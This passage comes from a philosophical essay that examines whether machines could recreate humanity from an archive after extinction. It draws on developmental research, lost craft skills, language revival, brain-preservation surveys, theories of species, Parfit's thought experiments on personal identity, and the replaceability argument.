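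The Romanian institutions provided food, beds and some supervision, but had few adults with time to respond to any one child. A machine nursery that supplied only milk, warmth and clean sheets would probably do similar damage. The Bucharest trial shows that children need responsive care, but it cannot show whether the carer has to be human, because the families and institutions it compared both had human carers.

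### Language without a teacher

Children can create a language if they have other children to communicate with. Before the 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from other deaf people and communicated with relatives through home signs, gestures that each family improvised. A school in Managua then grew from 25 deaf pupils in 1974 to 251 by 1983 (Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, 2024, *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*). The teachers used spoken Spanish, which most of the children could not follow. But the pupils signed to each other on the school bus and in the playground, as *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* recounts, and their shared gestures developed into Nicaraguan Sign Language.

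*Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) traced how the language changed as new pupils learned it. The researchers showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers and asked each to retell it to a friend. Ten had joined the signing community before 1984, ten between 1984 and 1993, and ten later. The researchers also filmed the hand gestures of ten hearing people who told the story in Spanish. They looked at how people described events such as rolling down a hill, which combine a manner of moving (rolling) with a path (down).

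The hearing speakers always showed the rolling and the going down in a single gesture, which copies how the event looks. Signers often used a separate sign for each, much as English uses two words. The earliest group did this in 27 per cent of the relevant expressions, the second group in 78 per cent and the third in 73 per cent. Separate signs are more useful because people can recombine them to describe new events. They can also be ambiguous, since "roll, descend" might mean that the cat rolled first and went down afterwards. Some signers removed this ambiguity by signing "roll, descend, roll".

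The children who arrived in the mid-1980s learned from teenagers and then reorganised what they had learned. The teenagers never fully adopted the changes. Ten signers per group is a small sample. Brentari and colleagues also found a similar difference between the first two groups using other scenes, but with only four signers in each. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* separates three processes that create such a language: individuals improvise, they interact with each other, and later learners take up the result. A single generation of recreated children could improvise and interact, but much of the grammar might not develop until their younger siblings or their own children learned the language.

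Growing up without a shared language may also make it harder to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had only ever used home signs. All four could work out what someone across a table was looking at. But when asked to predict what a newcomer would do with a matchbox that secretly held a key, they expected the newcomer to try it on a padlock, as if the newcomer already knew about the key. None of the four passed this test or a similar one with fake cookies. Among six signers from the first Nicaraguan group, one passed the matchbox test and three passed the cookie test. Eight hearing adults with almost no schooling did only a little better: three passed the matchbox test and four passed the cookie test. Schooling may therefore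 matter as well as language, though the groups are too small for the exact proportions to mean much.

The machines would have no reason to leave children in this position, because they could speak an existing language to them from birth. They would need to start early. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* reports that the age at which deaf people are first exposed to a language affects how they build simple sentences, even when that language is American Sign Language, which has a full grammar and many fluent users.

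### Could machines raise the first generation?

Machines have never raised a child from birth, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it is discouraging, because it suggests that recordings alone would probably not teach babies to talk. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American babies a dozen short sessions of Mandarin. The babies who played with a live speaker learned to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart, but those who got the same material from video or audio recordings did not.

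A machine that responds might do better than a recording. In a 2014 experiment by Sarah Roseberry and colleagues, two-year-olds learned new verbs from an adult on a live video call, but not from a video of the adult talking to another child. The call seems to have worked because the adult reacted to what the child did. Machines could do that too, and they could give every baby several carers who never got tired or left for another job. On this account, machine carers could avoid the main failing of the Romanian institutions.

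The experiment doesn't show whether the children also needed to see a human face, and they all had human families to go home to. In Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, baby rhesus monkeys raised without families clung to a cloth-covered dummy for comfort, but many grew up unable to play or mate normally. Females that became mothers often ignored or attacked their first infants, although many treated later ones better. William Mason and Gershon Berkson found in 1975 that monkeys raised with a moving dummy did not develop the compulsive rocking common among monkeys raised with a stationary one. A machine that could hold a baby, make eye contact and respond to crying would be a far better substitute than either dummy, but nobody knows how much better.

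The children would also have each other. Harlow's motherless monkeys did much better if they grew up with other young monkeys. There is similar evidence from six Jewish orphans who spent most of their first three years in the Terezín ghetto, where the adults looking after them could give them little. Anna Freud and Sophie Dann, who studied the children in England after the war, found them hostile to adults at first but intensely loyal to one another. They had serious emotional difficulties, yet they were learning English within a year and formed attachments to their new carers. But unlike the first children from the archive, they always had human adults around them.

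Machine care may therefore be good enough to keep children healthy and teach them to speak, especially if the machines had practised while human parents could step in. We can be less confident about adolescence, because teenagers learn what adult life is like partly by watching adults, and the first recreated children would all be the same age, with no human adults to watch. The machines could show them films of people working, quarrelling and growing old, but the children might find it strange that everyone in the films was dead, and they might feel like exhibits.

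### Skills that nobody wrote down

Even well-raised children could not recover every human skill from a library. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle or recognising a face. People can write some of it down with effort, but they may rely on some of it without knowing they have it.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was already in print, but none of them succeeded from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had a working laser, and even then some of them failed at first.

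The United States government had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. It stopped making Fogbank around 1989 and had kept few records of the process. By the time it needed more, nearly all the experienced staff had left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars working out how to produce it again. Some of their early batches were faulty because a modern cleaning step removed an impurity that the material needed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they would have left it out of even excellent notes.

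Old objects can sometimes help people recover techniques that written records don't fully explain. For centuries, smiths in the Near East forged Damascus blades, which have a pattern like flowing water, but the technique had died out by the nineteenth century. In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray reproduced the pattern, partly by analysing pieces of surviving swords. They traced it to tiny amounts of elements such as vanadium in the original ore. A machine civilisation would want to store tools, cloth and musical instruments alongside the books, but recreated children would lack the kind of practical experience that Pendray already had in forging steel.

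Skills can disappear quickly when the people who have them die at about the same time. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inughuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, even though many of them must have seen kayaks as children, and they hunted less successfully for about forty years. They recovered these skills only when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them.

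The machines could reduce such losses by learning the skills themselves during their sixty years with the last ten thousand people. A robot that could build a kayak could go on building them through the gap, so the knowledge would survive in working machines as well as in the archive. Japan's Ise shrine helps preserve carpentry skills in a similar way. Carpenters have rebuilt it roughly every twenty years since the seventh century, with some interruptions, and each rebuilding lets younger carpenters work beside older ones.

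This would work best for skills with a clear product, such as kayak building, because a machine can check whether the kayak floats. It would be much harder to check whether the machines had learned how to comfort a grieving friend or judge when teasing has gone too far. The machines might copy what people did without knowing which parts mattered, just as the Fogbank engineers didn't know that the impurity mattered. A hundred people also couldn't practise thousands of crafts at once, so many skills would stay with the machines until the population grew.

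### What made Hebrew's revival possible

The revival of Hebrew is a strong case for people who think an archive could restore a culture. By about 200 CE, no community spoke Hebrew as its everyday language. In 1881 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist born in the Russian Empire, moved to Jerusalem and resolved to speak only Hebrew at home. His son, born the following year, is usually described as the first native speaker in some 1,700 years. By 1922 the British administration of Palestine had made Hebrew an official language alongside English and Arabic. Around nine million people speak it today.

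But Hebrew had always been more than a written record. Jews read it aloud in prayer throughout those centuries, which preserved traditions of pronouncing it. Many boys learned to read it young. Scholars wrote letters, legal rulings and poetry in it, and Jews from different countries sometimes used it to talk to each other. So the revivers could draw on many people who already knew much of the language.

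They also had a practical reason to use Hebrew, which gave immigrants to Palestine who spoke Yiddish, Arabic, Russian, Ladino and other languages a common one. Schools taught in it, and the children took it home. All of these people already knew how to hold a conversation in another language, and they brought its habits into Hebrew. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that the revived language is a hybrid, with so much Yiddish and other European influence that it differs substantially from biblical Hebrew.

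The revival of the Wampanoag language of Massachusetts is closer to restoring a culture from the archive, because the language had gone without speakers for about 150 years and had no comparable tradition of daily reading. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird helped start a project to restore it from old documents, including a translation of the Bible printed in 1663. She worked out missing words and sounds from related languages that people still spoke. Her daughter grew up speaking Wampanoag. Few people speak it fluently, however, and all of them live among English speakers.

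A machine civilisation would have some advantages over both projects. It would have sound and video of native speakers, and the machines could speak the language fluently with the children every day. The vocabulary and grammar would probably survive well. But Hebrew's revivers brought human conversational habits from Yiddish or Russian, and these children would have to learn such habits from the machines or invent their own.

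### Where memories are stored

Books, crafts and languages belong to many people, so one person's death rarely destroys them. But a personal memory depends on the state of one brain.

Long-term memories can survive without continuous brain activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity ceases. *Structural brain preservation* points out that these patients wake up with their memories and personalities largely intact. Long-term memories must therefore depend mostly on stable brain structure. The leading candidate is the pattern and strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. When someone learns something, some synapses strengthen, others weaken and new ones form. Reactivating the group of neurons that was active during learning can bring the memory back, and researchers have made mice recall a particular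 fear by stimulating such cells with light.

In a survey of neuroscientists reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), about 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than molecular details inside the cells. But the respondents disagreed about which physical features someone would have to measure to read a memory. Biologists have no code for memory like the genetic code, in which three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein.

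Brain preservation is meant to keep the brain's structure intact until someone can read or repair it. In one method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels, which links the proteins together and stops decay within minutes. They then add a form of antifreeze so that the brain can be cooled to a glass-like solid without being torn by ice crystals. The method keeps the connections between cells visible under an electron microscope, but it stops all activity and the fixative is toxic, so a preserved brain could not simply be warmed up and restarted.

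*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes a test of whether memory survives cryogenic storage, in which tiny worms learned a behaviour and still showed it after revival. The worms have about 300 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and no independent group has repeated it.

### What the surveys asked

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues received answers from 312 neuroscientists in 2024, of whom 230 finished the survey. They asked the neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved by the aldehyde method would retain enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. They also asked how likely it was that someone could in theory use such a brain to build a whole brain emulation, a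 digital copy that behaves like the original. The median answer was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the activity of that person's brain cells beforehand.

In a later survey, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), the same three researchers asked 334 American physicians a similar question. The physicians imagined a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with tests showing an intact brain down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that a significant amount of the information needed for memory and personality remained, "such that it may be technologically possible to revive this patient". They were judging only whether revival might be possible. For it to happen, someone would still have to invent the technology and use it.

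Both figures are informed guesses about something nobody has done. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists contacted for the first survey replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30 per cent against 50, but the difference could be due to chance. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people for possible revival.

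The surveys assumed better conditions than most dying people get today, but the machines could nearly match them. They would have sixty years to record people's brain activity, and they could be at the bedside when each person died. The 62 per cent figure is therefore the most relevant one for anyone who agreed to both recording and preservation. People who refused, or who died in an accident far from help, would leave only what they had written or said.

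### How much storage a brain would need

A preserved brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so the machines could keep all ten thousand in a modest warehouse and postpone scanning them. Scanning would make copies possible, but it would need enormous amounts of storage. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, with some 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The raw images took up 1.4 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it at the same resolution would produce

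$$1.4\ \text{petabytes} \times 1{,}200{,}000 \approx 1.7\ \text{zettabytes}$$

Images of one person's brain would fill about 84 million 20-terabyte hard drives, roughly a trillion times the storage needed for the same person's genome.

The machines could compress the data, and the more they were willing to discard, the less they would have to store. In 2021 researchers showed that they could shrink such images up to 17-fold and still trace the neurons almost as accurately. At that rate, the images of one brain would take up about 100 exabytes, or five million drives. The machines could save far more space by keeping only the connectome, the map of neurons and their connections. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so recording which two neurons a synapse joins takes 74 bits, and five more could describe its strength. At about ten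 bytes per synapse, each person's connectome would take up one petabyte and fit on 50 drives. Ten thousand people would need ten exabytes, slightly less than the full genomes of everyone alive today.

But the smaller file might leave out the memories. Most of the neuroscientists in the 2025 survey thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, which a list of connections omits. The machines also couldn't save space by recording only each brain's differences from a reference copy, as they could with genomes, because the neurons in one person's brain don't match up one-to-one with those in another's. Until the machines knew which details mattered, they would be wise to keep the images or the brains themselves.

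Researchers are still far from mapping the connectome of a whole human brain. In 2024 an international team published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A 2025 map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord contains roughly 166,000 neurons. The largest detailed maps of mammal brains cover about a cubic millimetre. One of these, published in 2025, shows a piece of mouse visual cortex with more than 500 million synapses. A computer model built from a fly's connectome partly reproduced its feeding behaviour, but that behaviour is instinctive and didn't draw on memories from the fly's own life. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected the first emulation of a human brain around 2125.

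Even a perfect brain scan would not give the recreated children anyone's memories. A clone of a dead woman would form her own neural connections as she grew, and nobody knows how to rebuild an adult brain to match a scan. The machines would more likely run the scan as an emulation, though whether that would be the same woman is a separate question. If the emulation worked, the children could talk to someone who remembered being human and might remember lullabies.

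## Would the people made later be the same humanity?

Suppose recreation works, and the machines raise a hundred healthy children who speak a language from the archive. Premise 2 of the preservation argument is that they and their descendants would be humanity again. This might mean that they belong to the same species as the people who died, that they carry on the same community with its history, or that some of them are the very people who died.

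The machines could restore the human species without bringing back anyone who had died. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, accept that a clone of Hitler would not be Hitler, but point out that he would presumably still be human. Running a dead woman's brain scan on a computer might instead bring her back as a person who was no longer a living member of *Homo sapiens*.

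### Is a species an individual or a kind?

If *Homo sapiens* is a kind defined by its properties, as gold is, then anyone with the right properties is human, however long after extinction they are made. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, whatever its history, so if all the gold in the universe disappeared, an atom with 79 protons made later would still be gold.

The biologist Michael Ghiselin rejected this picture in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974). He argued that a species is an individual, like a single company, and that organisms are its parts rather than examples of it. A company can replace all its staff and remain the same company, but an identical business founded by strangers would be a different one. The philosopher David Hull took up the idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), which describes species as "historical entities", each tied to a particular stretch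 of space and time. "*Homo sapiens*" would then name one particular thing, as "France" does.

The main argument for this view comes from evolution. According to *The individuality thesis (3 ways)* (2016), Hull thought that species can evolve but classes cannot. Gold is defined by having 79 protons, so it could never gradually come to have 80. But a species can change almost any of its traits and still be the same species. Evolution by selection also depends on parents passing traits to offspring, which requires contact between the generations.

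Hull concluded that a species, "once extinct, can never come into existence again". He was making a point about what biologists mean by "species", not about technology. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* applies this view to people and concludes that if all humans died next year, humans could never arise again. If this view is right, premise 2 is false, at least about the species, however good the archive is.

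Fewer philosophers defend the view that species are kinds. Slater and Clatterbuck give the usual objection that the traditional version greatly overestimates how genetically alike the members of a species are. The consensus is that species have no intrinsic essences, but Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, defends a compromise in which a species' essence is partly intrinsic and partly historical. Biologists also have less demanding ways of sorting organisms, such as by overall similarity or by whether they can interbreed. Slater and Clatterbuck call these the easy cases, because neither test rules out a period with no living members.

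The interbreeding test is harder to pass if it requires organisms that can actually mate, a reading Slater and Clatterbuck attribute to the philosophers Helena Siipi and Leonard Finkelman. A cloned mammoth cannot mate with a dead one, so on this reading nobody could bring a species back. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that the test is too strict, since it would also put two women, or two people born many generations apart, in different species. Recreated people might pass even the strict test if the machines had frozen sperm. A recreated woman could then have a child by a man who died before the extinction, as some widows have done with their late husbands' sperm.

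### Does storage break the line of descent?

Someone who thinks species are individuals still has to say what would end one. Darwin wrote that a vanished group does not reappear because "the link of generation has been broken", but he could not have known about frozen cells. In *The nature of extinction* (2007), the French philosopher Julien Delord denies that a species' extinction is simply like a death, and argues that genetic technology turns species into kinds that people can recreate. By 2014 he was likening extinction to death much more closely, and wrote that an attempt to bring back a species from a cell or from genetic information would only produce a new individual, however similar.

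In *Meet the new mammoth, same as the old?*, Piotrowska (2018) thinks this later position goes too far. She borrows the philosopher Alastair Gunn's example of annual plants. All the adults die before winter and only the seeds survive, but nobody thinks a new species evolves each spring. As an example of a much longer gap, Slater and Clatterbuck cite a team that grew fertile plants from 30,000-year-old fruit tissue found in Siberian permafrost. They also think potatoes regrown from a seed bank after a thousand years would obviously still be potatoes.

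A defender of Delord could reply that a seed is already a living plant, so the species never lost its last member. Gunn anticipated this by imagining a species that survives the winter only as unfertilised eggs and sperm, and thought that even then we would not say a new species appeared in spring. *Homo sapiens* would be in that position if the archive held frozen eggs and sperm, and a frozen embryo is even closer to a seed. Hull's own argument seems to allow this. *Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem* (2019) presents it as requiring contact between organisms "or their parts (gametes and DNA)", and a thawed sperm can fertilise a thawed egg long after both donors have died.

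Skin cells and written sequences are harder to classify. Piotrowska proposes that one organism reproduces another only if it meets three conditions:

- **Overlap:** some of the offspring's material parts came from the parent.
- **Development:** those parts help the offspring develop its own ability to reproduce.
- **Persistence:** the parts, or copies descended from them, can pass to the next generation.

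The last condition excludes transplants, because a donated kidney dies with the person who received it. A child cloned from a frozen skin cell would meet all three conditions, since the cell's nucleus would supply the DNA for her whole body, including her eggs. A child whose DNA the machines had built from a sequence stored on a quartz disc would fail the first, even if every letter was correct. Piotrowska supports this by comparing synthetic DNA to a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, which owes its existence to the copyist and not to the original painting.

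The result is strange when applied to people. A woman cloned from a frozen cell and a man built from data on a disk could have children together, but only she would belong to *Homo sapiens*. The alternative, that stored information is enough to keep a species in existence, also has odd results. A species could go extinct the moment somebody erased a computer disk, which Gunn found hard to believe, and humanity could not go extinct while there was a readable genome in an Austrian salt cave.

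Piotrowska's line between copying and rewriting is also thinner than it looks. She allows DNA that scientists have multiplied with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), because each new double helix keeps one strand of the old one. But if scientists start with one molecule and double it 30 times, they get

$$2^{30} \approx 1.07\ \text{billion molecules}$$

and only two of them contain an original strand. The piece that ends up in an embryo would almost certainly contain nothing from the dead animal. What separates PCR from the quartz disc is then that an enzyme copies the molecule directly, while the disc route goes through a data file. It is hard to see why membership of a species should depend on that. Slater and Clatterbuck make a related point about ordinary descent, where no DNA molecule has to survive from the earliest generation to the latest. If overlap is strict, ordinary species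 fail the test, and if it includes chains of copying, many attempts at de-extinction pass.

Human involvement in reproduction doesn't seem to break the line of descent either. Odenbaugh, in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, points out that a baby conceived by IVF is plainly human, even though technicians combined the egg and sperm. The comparison works well for frozen embryos, but less well for a genome built from scratch.

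The machines could avoid most of this dispute by storing cells as well as sequences. They might then claim that *Homo sapiens* had only been dormant, like the Siberian plant, and had never gone extinct. Even if that were true, it would matter little, because every human being would still have died. The species could also survive while much that people care about disappeared, which is why some philosophers distinguish the species from humanity.

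### What humanity is made of

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The dictionary defines it as all living human beings, but she describes three cases in which she thinks human beings still exist and humanity does not. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone's life is wretched.

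The requirement for human bodies excludes machines, even ones that could do everything humans do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. On his definition, a machine civilisation could already be humanity and would not need an archive to keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who requires human bodies has to explain why they matter. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that they may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own species, even if they make no difference from the point of view of the universe. Machines might not feel that kinship, so on this explanation they would have less reason to care about human bodies.

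Finneron-Burns does not discuss a gap, but her definition seems to allow one, because it lists what humanity must have without requiring an unbroken history. Under this definition, the gap in the opening example would begin some time before the last death, when there were too few survivors to flourish or to carry on science and art. It would continue after the first birth, because a hundred babies in a machine nursery would have human bodies and the potential to reason, but not yet a culture.

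Many people would want more than this list. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines generations of humans who don't know that earlier ones existed, so each starts from scratch. He says the species survives in this case, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Finneron-Burns suggests that what is lost includes people's connections to past and future people, and their knowledge of what those people have done or will do. She doesn't include these connections in her own definition, but they are central to the idea of humanity as a community with a history.

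Some ties between generations would survive a gap. The recreated children could read the last people's diaries, watch their films and visit their graves, and might know more about them than most of us know about our great-grandparents. The last people could write letters to the children or leave them a half-finished symphony, though they would have to trust the machines to deliver it. Frick's isolated generations can neither learn about earlier people in these ways nor leave anything for later ones.

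The gap between extinction and recreation would take away the time that generations normally spend together. A grandmother can teach her grandson a song, hear him get it wrong and decide she likes his version better. People who died before the gap could leave messages for the recreated children, but they could not hear the replies.

Austria, Prussia and Russia divided the last of Poland between them in 1795, and most people regard the Poland that became independent in 1918 as the same country. But Poles lived through all of those years and taught their children Polish, so the nation continued without a state. After a human extinction, only the machines could pass anything on. If a baker taught a machine to make bread and the machine later taught a child, the teaching would be unbroken, but one of the teachers would not be human. Whether that preserves the community depends on whether the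 machines belonged to it or only kept its records. Machines that had let its last members die might have trouble claiming that they belonged.

### Parfit's teletransporter

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known thought experiments about whether a copy of someone could be that person. In one, a man on Earth steps into a scanner and presses a button. The scanner destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine uses it to build a body from new matter. The man on Mars remembers pressing the button. Parfit asks whether the man who stepped into the scanner has travelled to Mars, or died and left a replica.

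People who think he has travelled usually rely on psychological continuity. Parfit says a person today is psychologically connected to a past person if there are direct links between them, such as remembering what that person did, carrying out their intention or keeping their belief. The connection is strong if there are at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections, so an eighty-year-old may be continuous with a five-year-old whose life she has entirely forgotten.

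Other philosophers think survival depends on something physical. Eric Olson argues that each of us is a living organism, and others think we survive only as long as enough of the same brain does. Both views imply that the scanner kills the traveller.

Parfit then imagines a newer scanner that does not destroy the traveller. The traveller walks out of the booth, talks to his replica on Mars, and learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Both men remember the same childhood, but they can't both be the man who entered the booth. If they were, they would be the same person as each other, yet soon one will be dead and the other alive.

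Parfit also describes a case in which neither survivor seems to be the original, as the man on Earth does. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers, and each half can support all his memories and his character. There is no reason to identify him with one of the resulting people rather than the other, and he cannot be both, so it seems that he is neither. But if only one half had survived the operation, most people who accept psychological continuity would say that he had survived. Parfit finds it hard to believe that the survival of both halves could be as bad as death. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, and that identity is psychological continuity with only one later person.

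### Three products of an archive

Marta was one of the last ten thousand people, and she remembered a lullaby her grandmother sang. She let the machines freeze some of her skin cells, scan her brain in detail and preserve the brain itself when she died. The machines could use the cells, the scan and the brain in several ways.

The machines could clone Marta from a skin cell. On nearly every theory of personal identity, the clone would be a new person, because she would have a different body and brain and none of Marta's memories. Identical twins, for example, are two people who share a genome. A child from a thawed embryo would also be new, since nobody had yet lived that life. Even a complete archive of genomes and embryos would therefore bring back none of the people who died.

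The machines might instead build an adult brain to match the scan, or run the scan as an emulation. This would resemble Parfit's teletransporter, except that the scan would be kept for later instead of sent to Mars. Marta would wake up if psychological continuity is enough for survival, but if survival requires the same brain or organism, she would still be dead, and somebody new would mistakenly believe that she had been a child in Marta's house.

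But a child given only a few of Marta's memories, such as the lullaby, would still be herself. In another of Parfit's cases, surgeons copy some of Paul's memories of Venice into Jane's brain. She seems to remember a city she has never visited, but she is still Jane. Parfit calls these quasi-memories, which accurately represent an experience that somebody had, but not necessarily the person recalling it. If surgeons replaced more and more of Jane's mind with Paul's, Parfit thought, there would be no exact point at which she became Paul, and in the middle of the range the question of whether she was still Jane might have no true answer.

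Reviving Marta's brain, if that were possible, would satisfy the most theories. It would be the same organ, with the connections that her life had formed. But the machines would first have to make extensive repairs to reverse the effects of the fixative. Slater and Clatterbuck mention a stock example from metaphysics, a watch that a repairer takes apart and later reassembles. Most people would call it the same watch, but they might not if the repairer had replaced every part. Someone who thinks Marta was her brain would want to know how much of it remained after the repairs. Someone who thinks she was an organism would ask whether a dead organism can live again, and Slater and Clatterbuck note that some philosophers of religion have argued that it can.

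### One archive, opened three ways

The machines could open the archive ten years after the last death, produce a population from it and build a new Marta from the scan. They could also wait ten thousand years to do this, or open two identical copies of the archive at once on different continents, with each site producing its own population and its own Marta.

| Theory | After 10 years | After 10,000 years | Twice at once |
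|---|---|---|---|
| A species is an individual, and any gap ends it | Different species | Different species | Different species |
| A species is an individual, and material overlap continues it | Same species | Same only if stored cells or DNA are usable | Same species, two populations |
| A species is a kind | Same species | Same species | Same species |
| Humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Humanity again, once all are present | The same | Humanity again, in two places |
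| Humanity is a community with a history | Close continuation | Weaker continuation | Two communities with one past |
| A person survives through psychological continuity, if nobody else has it too | Marta | Marta | Neither is Marta |
| A person survives only with the same brain | A replica | A replica | Two replicas |

On Piotrowska's account, the extra 9,990 years matter only because radiation slowly damages frozen cells. If no usable cells or DNA remained, the machines would have to build genomes from the discs, and the resulting people would be a perfect imitation of *Homo sapiens* rather than members of the species. The outcome could therefore depend on the thickness of the shielding.

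The length of the gap matters more for humanity as a community. After ten years, the children could live in the last people's houses, among machines that had known those people. After ten thousand years, they would be about as distant from those people as we are from some of the first farmers. Whether the machines had kept human customs exactly or gradually changed them without noticing, the children might think of the dead as a lost civilisation and not as family.

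Two communities created from the same archive would still belong to one species, as people in the Americas and Eurasia did despite living almost entirely apart for more than ten thousand years. They could also share a past, like neighbouring countries that were once one. But opening the archive at two sites creates a problem for Marta's identity. If only one site had opened, the woman there would be Marta. Because the other site also opened, she is not, although her body and mind are no different. If the other site had opened a day later, she might have been Marta for a day and then become somebody else because of an event on another continent. A revived brain would avoid this problem because there is only one.

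### If identity is not what matters

A defender of the preservation argument could accept Parfit's conclusion and stop worrying about who counts as the same. If Marta knew that two women would wake with her memories and continue her plans, Parfit would tell her that this was about as good as ordinary survival. Perhaps the same is true of humanity, and we want a future in which people love each other, argue and write music, whether or not they count as the same humanity. Bostrom similarly doubts that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

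The philosopher Mark Johnston rejects Parfit's argument. He has argued that identity might not matter in a bizarre case such as the divided brain, yet still be what we reasonably care about in ordinary life. Parfit's traveller with the damaged heart may be glad that his replica will look after his children, and still be terrified of dying. Parfit thought this fear was natural but mistaken.

Moving from persons to humanity also takes an extra step. Parfit sets identity aside, but in his example the person who enters the machine and the person who comes out are still closely related psychologically. The last ten thousand people and a hundred new babies have no such relation. They are connected by descent, records and whatever customs the machines have kept alive, so the reply is only as strong as those connections.

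If the reply is right, premise 2 holds in a weaker form, in which the people made later need not be the same humanity as long as they have what was valuable about it. The argument then depends more on premise 1, because the machines would have to store enough to restore a way of life as well as bodies. It also depends more on premise 5, because anything important missing from the archive would count directly against the claim that what was valuable had come back. Premise 4 is largely unaffected, because the gap would remain whatever we called the people made after it. Premise 3 gains some support for people whose minds the machines could restore, as they might restore Marta's, but not for someone who left only a blood sample, because nobody in the recreated population would remember her life or continue her plans.

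Premise 6 becomes harder to defend if it doesn't matter whether the people made later are the same humanity, because the machines then need some other reason to make humans instead of different creatures with equal or better abilities. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with much better lives. Machines that agreed with him might never have a reason to recreate humans, even if they kept the archive in perfect condition.

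## What would be owed to the people who die?

If the machines use the archive to create people a century after the last human death, the new people will benefit. A woman who left only a blood sample will not live any longer as a result. Someone whose brain the machines preserved may be an exception on some theories of personal identity. For everyone else who died, the creation of new people would not make up for being left to die, just as births in a hospital do not make up for letting a patient die.

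Premise 3 of the preservation argument is that the people who die have no claim strong enough to forbid letting humanity go extinct. A defender might argue that new people make up for those who died, or that the machines never owed the dying a rescue.

### Can new people make up for the dead?

The idea that one life can make up for another is familiar from debates about eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating bacon by arguing that pigs benefit from the demand for it, because farmers would not otherwise breed them. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. Its premise is that killing an animal can be acceptable if another animal, with a life at least as pleasant, takes its place.

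Singer thinks this follows from the "total" view, on which we should produce as much happiness as possible, even by creating new beings. Animals are then like jugs of happiness, and breaking one does no harm if its contents go into another without spilling. On the "prior existence" view, we should consider only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, so a new pig's pleasure cannot offset the death of the pig it replaces.

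Singer denies that people are replaceable in this way. A person may want to finish a degree, have children or simply go on living, and her death frustrates those wishes, whoever is born afterwards. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's wishes can outweigh hers, then new wishes created to replace hers should be able to outweigh them too. Singer replied that creating a wish is like running up a debt, and satisfying the wish only pays the debt off. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is water to drink. On this account, a recreated population with all its wishes satisfied would only break even, while the frustrated wishes of the dead would still count as a loss.

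McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that this reply is untenable. If an unsatisfied wish counts against a life and satisfying it only removes that negative, no life could ever be better than neutral, and since everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled, it would be better if nobody were born. Singer avoids that conclusion by allowing that happiness, love and knowledge also have value, which can make it permissible to create people despite their unfulfilled wishes. But McMahan argues that if this value can outweigh the frustrated wishes in a new person's life, enough of it could also outweigh an existing person's wish to stay alive.

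McMahan bases his own defence of persons on their interests. The strength of someone's interest in her future depends on how good that future would be and how closely her mind now is connected with her mind then. An adult's interest in living is therefore much stronger than a newborn's. McMahan also thinks we have more reason to benefit someone who exists than to create someone who would receive the same benefit. Suppose we could either save a woman of 20, who would then live to 80, or create a person who would live to 60. Either choice would produce sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons for both.

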